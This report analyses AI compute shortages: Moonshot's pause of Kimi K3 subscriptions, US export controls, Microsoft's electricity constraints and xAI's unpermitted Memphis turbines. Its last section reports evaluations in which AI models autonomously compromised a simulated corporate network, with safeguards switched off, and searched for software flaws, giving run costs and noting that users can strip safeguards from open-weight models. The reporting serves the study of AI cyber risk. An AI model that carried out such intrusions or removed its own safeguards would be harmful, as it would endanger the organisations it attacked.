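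Large models can also be late or disappointing without a chip shortage. 华尔街见闻 quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who compared Google's trouble with the earlier disappointments of Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 4. Developers had such failures even when chips were easier to get.

A release does not prove that a developer has enough chips. DeepSeek released V4-Pro while it had too little computing power to serve everyone who wanted it. The shortage was visible in the limits on traffic and in a footnote about the price.

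## Kimi K3: a shortage at the maker of an open model

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched a very large new model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Three days later it stopped selling new subscriptions to its Kimi assistant because demand had taken up nearly all of its computing capacity. On 27 July Moonshot published the model's weights (its parameters), and other companies began selling access to K3 on their own machines. The shortage therefore limited Moonshot's own service much more than it limited the use of K3.

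### The pause in subscriptions

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July on its website, in its programming agent Kimi Code and through its API, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. On the evening of 19 July, Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions. It said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and were close to the limit of its chips, and that it would devote its available computing power to existing subscribers and admit new ones in stages as it added capacity (杨, 2026, *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*).

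Moonshot stopped only new consumer subscriptions, as TechNode noted. The next day, it told existing subscribers in Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026) that they could keep, renew and upgrade their plans. It was preparing new plans for everyone else but lacked the capacity to offer them and could not say when they would be available.

Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models*, cite an estimate of more than 930,000 Kimi downloads in the week after K3's launch, triple the previous week's number. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but thought the main problem was probably that it had not foreseen how popular K3 would be. He also called the model "very demanding" to run, according to WPXI's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions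 as demand swamps capacity* (2026).

Moonshot had little spare capacity to absorb such a mistake. Its previous big release, K2.5, had already forced it to tighten its API quotas early in the year. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that some business customers had committed tens of millions of dollars to secure priority.

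Sales had resumed by 19 October, when Kimi's *Membership Subscription Benefits* listed five new plans for China, so the pause lasted at most three months. The cheapest new plan, at 49 yuan (about $7) a month, does not include the programming agent Kimi Code, although all the old paid plans did. Moonshot had announced in July that it would separate the two so that it could match computing power to demand more closely. New customers who want Kimi Code now have to pay at least 99 yuan.

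### Other companies' chips

When Anthropic runs short of chips for Fable 5, no other company can offer the model without its agreement, because Anthropic keeps the weights private. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so the two kinds of model have different limits:

use of a closed model ≤ capacity the developer owns, rents or arranges

use of an open model ≤ the developer's capacity + the capacity of everyone else who runs it

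Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for. He also points out that Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and API access.

On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison (2026) found seven companies offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is 30 per cent of the price of Fable 5. For customers willing to use another provider, Moonshot's shortage mattered for eight days at most.

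Moonshot AI's licence for K3 requires a business that sells access to language models to get a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. The licence for the earlier K2 model had only required large companies to display the model's name. The new condition covers most of the big cloud companies, which have the most chips. Kyle Chan expected Databricks, a large data company, to offer K3, but it would first have needed an agreement with Moonshot. Companies that run the model only for their own staff don't need one.

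Publishing weights also doesn't add to the supply of chips. A company that wants to host K3 has to take chips from other work or rent more in a tight market. Customers also get less use out of a larger model for the same money. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out AI chips, charges nearly four times as many credits for output from K3 as for Kimi K2.7-Code, an older Moonshot model.

### The hardware for one copy

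K3 is far too large for a home computer. Moonshot stores most of its 2.8 trillion parameters in MXFP4, the four-bit format that DeepSeek also used for V4:

2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 1,400 gigabytes

Scaling factors and the parts that Moonshot stores more precisely bring the total to about 1,560 gigabytes. Each token uses only 104 billion parameters, but different tokens use different ones, so a provider normally keeps all the parameters in the chips' memory. The best gaming cards have 32 gigabytes each, so it would take about 50 of them just to hold the model.

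| Chips for one copy | Servers | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 1 | about 2,300 GB |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 1 | about 2,300 GB |
| 16 Nvidia H200 | 2 | about 2,260 GB |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 4 | 2,560 GB |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the makers of a popular program for running AI models, lists the two single-server options. AMD (2026) tested the second one itself. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists the pair of H200 servers. It does not list the H100, but Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour.

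That is $1,536 a day, which a medium-sized company can afford. If its staff send 25 input tokens for each output token, as in Epoch AI's estimate for Meta, a million output tokens and the matching input cost this much from Moonshot:

25 × $3 + $15 = $90

For $1,536 a day, the company could buy about 17 million output tokens, enough for 17 people who use AI as much as Meta's average employee. If 80 per cent of the input were stored and qualified for Moonshot's discount, the same money would cover about 43 people. A company with more such users than that could save money by renting the H100s, provided they were fast enough for everyone.

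Serving the public efficiently takes more hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips. Nearly every layer of K3 divides its parameters into 896 experts, and each token uses 16 of them. The average load on an expert is therefore:

tokens per expert = tokens processed together × 16 ÷ 896

A provider has to process 5,600 tokens together to give each of K3's experts 100 tokens. With only a few users, each expert gets one or two tokens at a time, so large providers can run K3 more cheaply per token than small ones.

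The 21,000 GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could hold 189,000 copies of K3, at eight chips per copy, if they ran nothing else. The limit on K3 is therefore how many of those chips their owners will make available for it, and at what price.

### Earlier rationing in China

Chinese developers had been rationing access long before K3. DeepSeek stopped selling API credit in early February 2025, soon after its R1 model became famous, because it lacked capacity. The Japan Times (2025) reported that sales resumed after nearly three weeks, with computing power still limited during the day. Like K3, R1 was an open-weight model, so customers could run it on other companies' chips in the meantime.

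Caixin reported in *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) that by April 2026 both AI developers and cloud companies were limiting access and raising prices, largely because programming assistants used so much computing power. An AI-generated summary published with the article gives details for individual companies. In January Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to 20 per cent of their previous level. It raised prices in February and March, and gave some customers refunds in April. Alibaba's cloud business stopped selling its basic coding package and often sold out of the more expensive one. Tencent and Baidu set quotas on their cloud services.

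During the Spring Festival holiday, Alibaba's Qwen team suspended less important work to free computing power for its models, and ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant. Both are among China's richest technology companies and have large data centres of their own. If even they had to ration computing power, Moonshot's small size and poor forecast cannot fully explain its shortage.

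A worldwide chip shortage explains some of it. Anthropic also tightened Claude's quotas in the same spring, even though American developers can buy the best chips. Chinese companies faced both the shortage and the US export controls.

### What the export controls changed

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Several reports on K3 linked the pause to China's difficulties, including *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) and *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (Semafor, 2026).

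There is evidence that Moonshot works with weaker chips. According to the footnotes in *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical summary of the model, the company ran one benchmark on Nvidia's H20 instead of the usual H100 and used a version of another benchmark adjusted for the H20. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the export controls, and the chip calculates far more slowly than the H100. The footnotes do not specify which chips Moonshot used to train K3 or to serve its subscribers.

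Without the controls, Moonshot would still have had to pay for its chips. Its annual revenue was about $100 million in March. At the late-April price of $4.95 an hour, renting a B200 cost about $43,000 a year, so all of that revenue would have paid for only about 2,300 of them. Moonshot had also raised $500 million from investors in late 2025, but it would have been bidding in a nearly sold-out market.

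The controls probably limited what Chinese companies could serve, mainly by making it harder for them to expand. An American company that underestimates demand can rent the best chips as soon as they are available. A Chinese company had to rely on permitted chips, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad or Huawei's small output. Su's explanation fits this. Moonshot may have run out of computing power in July because it forecast demand poorly, but the controls help explain why it had so little in reserve.

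The controls limited the use of K3 much less after 27 July, because providers outside China could run it on B300 chips that Moonshot could not legally buy. For those providers' users, the controls changed who ran the model and who earned money from running it.

Renting chips abroad was an important way round the controls because they never had to enter China. The US rule of November 2026 closed this route in South-East Asia.

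The rule is likely to hurt training more than the use of finished models. If a Chinese developer loses its rented chips in South-East Asia, companies from other countries can still host its open-weight models, and people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded. But nobody else will train the developer's next model for it. The rule could therefore make open release more attractive to Chinese developers while delaying their new models.

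### Did scarcity make Chinese models more efficient and open?

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company could not simply add more computing power, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". Fortune (2026) likewise attributes Chinese developers' search for efficiency to the export controls. This explanation makes Moonshot look good, but K3 does contain substantial savings in computing power. Moonshot estimates that K3's scaling efficiency, roughly how much a model improves for a given amount of computing power, is about 2.5 times K2's.

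One of the savings is in the computation needed for long inputs. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot replaces the usual step of processing every earlier token with a running summary of fixed size. The other 24 layers still process the whole text. According to Moonshot, this design lets K3 generate text up to 6.3 times faster when the input is a million tokens long.

These savings did not end Moonshot's shortage, because K3 is also much larger, with nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2.6. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for Kimi in April. It used much of the efficiency gain to make a better model instead of serving more people with one like K2.6.

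It is also hard to tell how much of the efficiency came from scarcity. American developers have strong reasons to cut costs too. Google, for example, made its Flash models use fewer tokens. With more chips, Chinese developers might have found the same methods, or found others sooner by running more experiments.

Chan and O'Brien report that the US government accused Moonshot of using covert, though not necessarily illegal, methods to build K3 with the help of Fable. American politicians and AI companies have accused Chinese start-ups of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's government calls these claims groundless. If Moonshot did distill Fable, some of K3's efficiency came from computing power that Anthropic had already used. But Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about 18 days before K3's launch, so it could have contributed only to the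 last stages of training.

The evidence that the controls pushed developers towards Chinese chips is stronger for DeepSeek, which reworked V4 for Huawei chips, than for Moonshot. The guides published with K3 cover Nvidia and AMD hardware. K3's four-bit format would also suit Huawei's Ascend 950, but Moonshot says it chose the format for broad compatibility.

Open release has several other causes. Meta popularised it in 2023 with its Llama models, and OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some of their smaller models even though they face no export controls. Xi Jinping, China's president, has endorsed open-source AI, and a young company can use free weights to win customers abroad. Kyle Chan thinks limited computing power makes the strategy more attractive but does not fully explain it. Moonshot promised K3's weights on launch day, three days before it stopped selling subscriptions, so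 the July surge did not cause their release. But Moonshot had tightened its API quotas after K2.5, so it may have expected to run short of computing power.

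## Electricity: Microsoft's idle chips and the gas turbines in Memphis

A company that wants to run a large model such as Kimi K3 needs chips and a building with enough electricity to run them. In late 2025 Microsoft had chips but too few such buildings, which mostly held back new customers of its cloud service. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened data centres around Memphis quickly by generating power with gas turbines. SpaceX now runs these sites and rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. The first site gave Anthropic a large amount of extra capacity within weeks. Civil rights and environmental groups say xAI opened the sites quickly by running turbines illegally and polluting the air.

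### The chips Microsoft could not plug in

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared on a podcast with Sam Altman and discussed whether the industry might soon have too much computing power. Nadella said his biggest problem was electricity. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* quotes him as saying that Microsoft could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and he said this was already happening. He had enough chips but not enough "warm shells" to plug them into.

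A shell is a data centre without its computers. In the property trade, a cold shell is little more than walls and a roof. A warm shell also has working power and cooling, so the owner can install racks of chips and switch them on.

A warm shell, a data center building with power and cooling ready for chips, can take years to prepare. The developer applies for a grid connection, and the grid operator studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load. If they can't, the operator first has to build new lines or substations, and transformers take two to three years to arrive. Large gas turbines for generating power on site take about five years.

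Chips lose value while they sit idle, because faster ones come out every year or so. Nadella told investors that Microsoft buys some chips of each generation instead of filling all its data centres with a single generation.

Microsoft does not disclose how many AI chips it owns, as eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* points out, and Nadella did not say how many were idle. Plans for a data centre at Loughton, near London, give an idea of the scale. It was to run 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips on 50 megawatts:

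50,000 kilowatts ÷ 23,040 chips ≈ 2.2 kilowatts per chip

At that rate, every 100 megawatts that arrive late leave about 46,000 chips without power.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, described the same problem on the October 2025 earnings call. She said that over the past few years the company had been short of "the space or the power" for chips more than of the chips themselves. In the spring of 2025 she had expected shortfalls to last beyond June of that year, according to CIO Dive. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," she said in October. Microsoft (2025) now expected to remain short of capacity until at least the end of June 2026.

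### A shortage partly of Microsoft's own making

Slow grids are only part of the explanation. In early 2025 Microsoft froze construction projects that SemiAnalysis put at 1.5 gigawatts, all planned to come online in 2025 and 2026. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by 李 in *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, Hood feared at the time that the company was building too much. Many executives later regretted the pause and saw it as an important cause of the shortage.

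The frozen projects' 1.5 gigawatts would power about 690,000 GB300 chips at 2.2 kilowatts each. But Microsoft uses only about 2 of its 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for AI chips. At the same share, the frozen projects would have powered about 115,000 chips.

Microsoft also chose to turn down some business for reasons other than a lack of electricity. In October 2025, an analyst asked Nadella about talk that another cloud company had taken business that should have been Microsoft's. Nadella replied that he refuses demand that is too concentrated in one customer or place, or that is only for AI chips, without storage and ordinary computing. Those customers had to find capacity elsewhere.

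By the summer of 2026 Microsoft was catching up on buildings. It opened 31 data centres in the second quarter and added a gigawatt of capacity. Over the previous year it had nearly halved the time between a chip's arrival and its first use in its largest regions. The share of its capital spending that went on chips and other short-lived equipment rose from about half in the third quarter of 2025 to about two thirds in the second quarter of 2026. This rise is consistent with Microsoft having more finished buildings to fill, although higher component prices also contributed to it.

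Demand was also growing, so the shortage continued. Hood told investors in July that customers still wanted more capacity than Microsoft could supply, and that the company quickly found buyers for any it freed through better software or faster installation (Microsoft, 2026). This time she gave no date for the shortage to end. Foley (2026), a journalist who has covered Microsoft for decades, concluded that customers should expect limits for the foreseeable future.

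### Which customers had to wait

The best evidence that shortages delay customers comes from Azure, the cloud service through which other companies rent Microsoft's computers. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Forecasts Show Data Center Crunch Persisting Into 2026* (2025), citing people familiar with the company's internal forecasts, reported that many of Microsoft's American data-centre regions were short of space or servers, and that it was restricting new Azure subscriptions in Northern Virginia, Texas and other important locations until the middle of 2026.

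Microsoft's salespeople directed customers to regions with spare capacity, which can complicate a customer's systems and increase the time data takes to travel, according to a longer version of the Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives (2025). Apurva Kadakia, who helps companies move to the cloud at Hexaware Technologies, said that some customers went to another provider, while others moved only their most important work to Azure and waited to move the rest until it had space.

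Microsoft replied that most of its American regions had enough capacity for existing customers to keep growing. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that in unusual cases the company compensates customers for the extra cost (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Like OpenAI after the launch of GPT-5, Microsoft served existing customers first and made new ones wait.

Europe had similar trouble. In the blog post *Azure capacity constraints in Europe*, Kinane (2026), an Azure specialist, expects the limits to last for years and considers the North Europe region the worst affected. In autumn 2026, Microsoft announced higher prices for storage and certain virtual machines (rented shares of a server) in some regions.

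Microsoft's own AI products fared better. On the October 2025 call, Hood said the company gave computing power first to its Copilot assistants, its security products and GitHub, its service for programmers. It also reserved some for its researchers and product teams. Most of the lost revenue was Azure's, though she could not say how much that was. She did not name any Microsoft product that the shortage had delayed. By July 2026, businesses were paying for more than 30 million Copilot subscriptions, and the health service in England was giving the assistant to 505,000 staff.

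The shortage of electricity therefore mainly slowed companies that wanted to build their own services on Azure. Not all of those services involved AI. Five sixths of Microsoft's capacity runs ordinary computing such as databases and websites, and the restrictions on new subscriptions covered Azure as a whole. AI and ordinary computing are hard to separate, since AI agents also rely heavily on ordinary processors to run programs and search files. One large Microsoft site near Atlanta, which should gain about 300 megawatts in 2026, is mainly for ordinary processors.

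Azure also grew faster during the shortage. Its revenue rose 40 per cent year on year in the third quarter of 2025 and 48 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, when it reached $33.17 billion (Wheatley 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). On those figures, each further percentage point of growth would have added about $220 million to revenue in that last quarter. The shortage limited Azure's growth, but its customers together still used far more computing power than a year earlier.

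### Renting somebody else's power

Microsoft tried to avoid the wait by renting from neoclouds, younger companies that specialise in data centres for AI. By November 2025 it had committed more than $60 billion to them. About $23 billion of this was for the British start-up Nscale, which was to provide about 200,000 GB300 chips in Britain, Norway, Portugal and Texas, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025).

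But neoclouds also need sites, builders and grid connections. Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, below the more than $50 billion it had forecast (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood blamed delays at neoclouds for the lower spending (ServerNews, 2026, *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД*), and Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion.

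IREN, one of the late suppliers, is building a data centre for Microsoft in Texas. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reported that the site might take weeks or months longer than planned. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) added that IREN had pushed its target of $4 billion in annualised AI cloud revenue into 2027. Microsoft began reviewing its projects with the neoclouds IREN, Nscale and Nebius, and dropped some that it considered risky.

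Loughton is the clearest case of a missing grid connection. Nscale was to open the site in early 2027, with Microsoft as the main tenant. Grid officials then told Nscale they did not expect to supply power until the 2030s, and Microsoft withdrew in October 2026. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) quotes Nscale blaming a grid problem that affects all of London. Nscale still wants to build there and is looking for other sources of power. Microsoft said its decision concerned only this site.

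Microsoft also plans to build far more capacity itself, going from 12 gigawatts to more than 38 by 2032. About a third of the larger figure would be for AI chips. In June 2026 it announced a campus of about 2 gigawatts in Pecos, Texas. Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026) gives an investment period of five to seven years, so a customer who needs computing power in 2027 can't count on much of the new capacity. The first part of Fairwater, Microsoft's large site in Wisconsin, was fully running by June 2026, and the next is due in 2028.

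### A data centre in 122 days

xAI built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days, according to Rallies' *SpaceX Leases Memphis Data Center to Anthropic, Secures Google AI Contracts*. It chose an empty factory in March 2024, which saved it from having to put up a building, and had the data centre running by July. Satellite images show gas turbines on the site that June, when the county had no air permit on file for them.

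Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in its directory of data centres, estimates that the site now has 340 megawatts of power for its computers, nearly seven times what Nscale planned for Loughton. The site cost about $12.9 billion and has the computing power of 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Turbines can pay off even if their electricity is expensive. On five-year contracts, a megawatt of AI data centre brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year in the autumn of 2026. Suppose electricity from turbines costs $200 per megawatt-hour, several times a typical American wholesale price:

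1 megawatt × 8,760 hours × $200 ≈ $1.75 million a year

That is less than a fifth of even the lowest rent. A company that waits a year for cheap grid electricity gives up far more in rent than it saves on power, and it may also fall behind its competitors.

xAI used the same method for a larger data centre in Memphis, Colossus 2. It put the turbines just across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi.

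### The dispute over the turbines

The United States normally requires a large source of air pollution to have a permit, and regulators can demand equipment that reduces its emissions. In February 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave xAI the 60 days' notice that the law requires before a private group can sue over air pollution. In April it sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech for running 27 turbines in Southaven without a permit. Two environmental law groups, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), represent the NAACP.

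| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | The NAACP announces that it intends to sue. Mississippi's regulator holds a public hearing on a permit |
| 10 March | The regulator allows xAI to install and operate 41 turbines |
| 9 April | SELC appeals against the permit on behalf of the NAACP and two other groups |
| 14 April | The NAACP sues over the 27 turbines |
| 6 May | The NAACP asks the court to stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continues |

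SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives the dates of the permit and the appeal. SELC's lawyers argue that the regulator relied on faulty data that understated the pollution, and they call the three weeks between the hearing and the approval absurdly short.

The lawsuit depends partly on whether the turbines are mobile. Federal law makes some exceptions for mobile machines, usually something like a backup generator that a car can tow. The plaintiffs say that each of xAI's turbines weighs 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is more than 100 feet (30 metres) long, according to Bloomberg's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The legal definition quoted by DeSoto County News also seems to favour them, because it treats a turbine as stationary if it is not "self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function". A turbine that arrives on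 a trailer and then stays in one place to generate power would fit that description. xAI could still argue that the plant is temporary.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also concluded that turbines of this kind need permits before they run. Earthjustice published thermal drone images showing unpermitted turbines operating in Southaven nearly two weeks after the EPA's ruling. In May the plaintiffs said that xAI had added more unpermitted turbines instead of shutting any down (SELC, *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution*, 2026).

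Earthjustice estimates that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and 180 tonnes of fine particles a year (The Law Reporters, *NAACP Sues Musk's xAI, Alleging Illegal Operation of Gas Turbines in Mississippi*). Nitrogen oxides help form smog and can harm the lungs. SELC believes the 27 turbines are probably the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in greater Memphis, and SELC (2026) also lists soot and formaldehyde among the pollutants. Many people living near the plant are Black, and the NAACP objects that such communities bear the harms of new technology.

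These figures come from xAI's opponents and describe what the turbines could emit in a year, which may be more than they actually emit. But even if the plant emits only half as much, it is a large new source of pollution for nearby residents. Air measurements from the surrounding neighbourhoods, taken before and after the turbines started, would show residents' exposure more directly.

The financial penalty is unlikely to deter xAI. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). If a court applied the full amount to each of the 27 turbines, xAI would owe about $3.4 million a day. From December 2026, Anthropic alone was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or about $100 million a day. A court order to switch the turbines off would matter much more, because Colossus 2 would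 lose their power until xAI replaced it.

### Anthropic and Google move in

On 6 May 2026, the day the NAACP asked for the turbines to be stopped, Anthropic announced that it would take over all of Colossus 1's computing power. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts within the month.

SpaceX could spare the chips because its own AI assistant, Grok, did not have enough users to use the site's full capacity. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was heading for more than $40 billion. The site was also hard to use for training, because it contains several generations of Nvidia chips and SpaceX struggled to link it to Colossus 2 and Colossus 3, which are more than ten miles away.

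Chips have to work in sync during training, so the faster ones wait for the slower ones, and distance between chips adds further delay. Inference does not have this problem, which is why, according to Tom's Hardware, the site was better suited to serving Anthropic's customers than to training Grok.

The lease eased Anthropic's shortage. The company had tightened Claude's peak-hour quotas in late March, and it now said the new capacity would let it raise usage limits (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026)). But 300 megawatts was not enough to end the shortage. A month later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks.

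The lease probably increased the world's total use of AI. If much of Colossus 1 was idle before the lease, Claude's users gained computing power that nobody else lost. To the extent that SpaceX was using the site for research, the lease moved computing power from Grok's development to Claude's customers. Fortune's account supports the view that much of the site was idle, and because the site was difficult to train on, SpaceX gave up less than the number of chips suggests.

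It is harder to say how much of Anthropic's relief came from the turbines. They helped Colossus 1 to open quickly in 2024, but the 27 turbines in the lawsuit supply Colossus 2, so a court could shut them down without affecting Colossus 1, which Anthropic leased in May. But the agreement has since grown. Even at the high market rent for an H200 in late November, the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 would cost about $1 billion a month, a third of what Anthropic was due to pay from December. The rest must be for capacity elsewhere, and SpaceX's other large data centres are Colossus 2 and 3. Anthropic therefore probably depends for part of its service on turbines that it did not build.

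Google also signed a computing deal with SpaceX, according to LeoDex's *SpaceX leases Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic after GPU latency issues*. Google owns far more data centres than Anthropic, but in the spring it still could not supply all the Gemini capacity that Meta wanted. The public terms do not show which Google products benefited from the deal.

The tenants cannot count on keeping this capacity. Musk has said that SpaceX could take computing power back. By November, Anthropic had decided to give up some of its older chips, while SpaceX was cutting rents for small clusters.

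### Cancelled, delayed or moved

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from about 485 in 2025. On average over the year, the extra demand is:

(1,000 − 485) terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 59 gigawatts

That is about as much as 170 sites like Colossus 1 would use with their computers running at full power. The projection already allows for shortages of grid connections and equipment. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers want to build much more than the projection assumes and far more than the grids can now support, and some of these projects will never open. Local politics also limits construction. The governors of Texas and New York, among others, have called for a pause in new data-centre campuses, according to 李's summary of the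 Bloomberg report.

Currence found that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October. This is the best measure of how many are late, but it is rough. It leaves out sites that are under construction but behind schedule, like IREN's in Texas. It probably also includes speculative projects by inexperienced developers that never had a tenant or a realistic claim to electricity. When one of these fails, the announced total falls but nobody loses computing power.

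It also matters whether a project is cancelled, delayed, or replaced by one elsewhere, and the answer can be different for the site than for its customers.

| Case | The site | The customers |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | Cancelled | Developers have to find other sites |
| Loughton, England | Delayed to the 2030s unless Nscale finds other power | Microsoft left and can use other sites |
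| Stargate, Britain | Paused | OpenAI has to use computing power elsewhere in the meantime |
| IREN, Texas | Weeks or months late | Microsoft gets the capacity later |
| Microsoft's frozen 1.5 gigawatts | Delayed by Microsoft's own decision | Some Azure customers waited or left |
| Azure in Northern Virginia and Texas | Open, but restricted for new subscriptions | Some moved to other regions or providers, others waited |

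A delay at one site reduces total AI use mainly when electricity is scarcer than chips, because the chips then stay in storage until a site is ready. When chips are scarcer, their owner can send them to another building that has power, and the total hardly changes. Microsoft was short of electricity when Nadella spoke in late 2025. A year later, the chips meant for Loughton would have been easier to use elsewhere. Nscale's agreement with Microsoft also covered sites in Norway, Portugal and Texas, and rents for new chips were about four times as high as in early March, so other companies with power would have wanted them too.

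Moving is harder for customers whose data must stay in a particular country. By October 2025 Azure customers in 33 countries were developing cloud and AI services within their own borders to meet this requirement. A British company that can use a data centre in Norway loses little if the one in Loughton opens ten years late, but a hospital or government office that has to keep its data in Britain may have to wait, use a smaller model or pay more for existing capacity.

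## How much computing power harmful uses need

A shortage that reduces total AI use doesn't reduce every harm equally. Someone who wants to break into one company may need a model for less than a day, while a company that wants to replace half its staff with AI agents needs a lot of computing power every working day. The best cost figures are for cyberattacks, because testers and security companies have published what they spent.

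### An attack for $168

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its quickest run cost about $50.

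Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies for public users, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login details. An attack on a real company could cost much more, or fail. OpenAI offers the version with fewer restrictions only to approved security specialists, so the public can't simply buy such an attack for $168.

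A shortage would make little difference to this cost. In April 2026 The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that the rent for a Blackwell chip had risen 48 per cent in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour. If OpenAI had passed on a rise of that size in full, the median run would have cost:

$168 × 1.48 ≈ $249

A rise in the price of a run from $168 to $249 would deter only attackers who expected to gain an amount between those two figures. If attacking a well-defended company took 100 runs, the bill would rise from $16,800 to $24,900, which a criminal group hoping for a large ransom could still afford.

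Newer models have also cut the cost faster than the shortage could raise it. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for the same network. Computing prices would have had to rise about two and a half times to cancel the newer version's saving.

### Cheap open models are still less capable

Open-weight models can be even cheaper. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token attempt to attack an older, weakly defended network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

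These attempts use a tiny part of the world's computing power. The world uses 100 million tokens, enough for one attempt, every fiftieth of a second, according to Exponential View's estimate of traffic. A thousand attackers could make one attempt each with 20 seconds' worth of that traffic. Even a severe shortage would leave enough computing power for these attacks.

But the cheap attempts failed. GLM-5.2 stalled well before the end of the simulated attack, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as an older, mid-range Claude model. Attackers who relied on these models were limited by the models' capabilities rather than by the cost of running them.

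That protection may not last long. The institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. The institute warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the most recent advances. If an open model does match them, users will be able to remove its safeguards, and its developer won't be able to withdraw copies people have downloaded. A shortage could reduce this risk by delaying the model's training, but it would do little after the model had been downloaded.

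### Searching for unknown flaws costs more

Finding new flaws in widely used software is much more expensive than the simulated attack, because most searches find nothing important. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand searches of the OpenBSD operating system. The search that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be. The expected cost depends on the chance of success:

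expected cost of a find = cost per search ÷ chance that a search succeeds

Each search cost $20 and one in a thousand succeeded, so the find cost $20,000. The same searches also produced several dozen less serious findings, at a few hundred dollars each. An attacker who could use any of those would need much less money.

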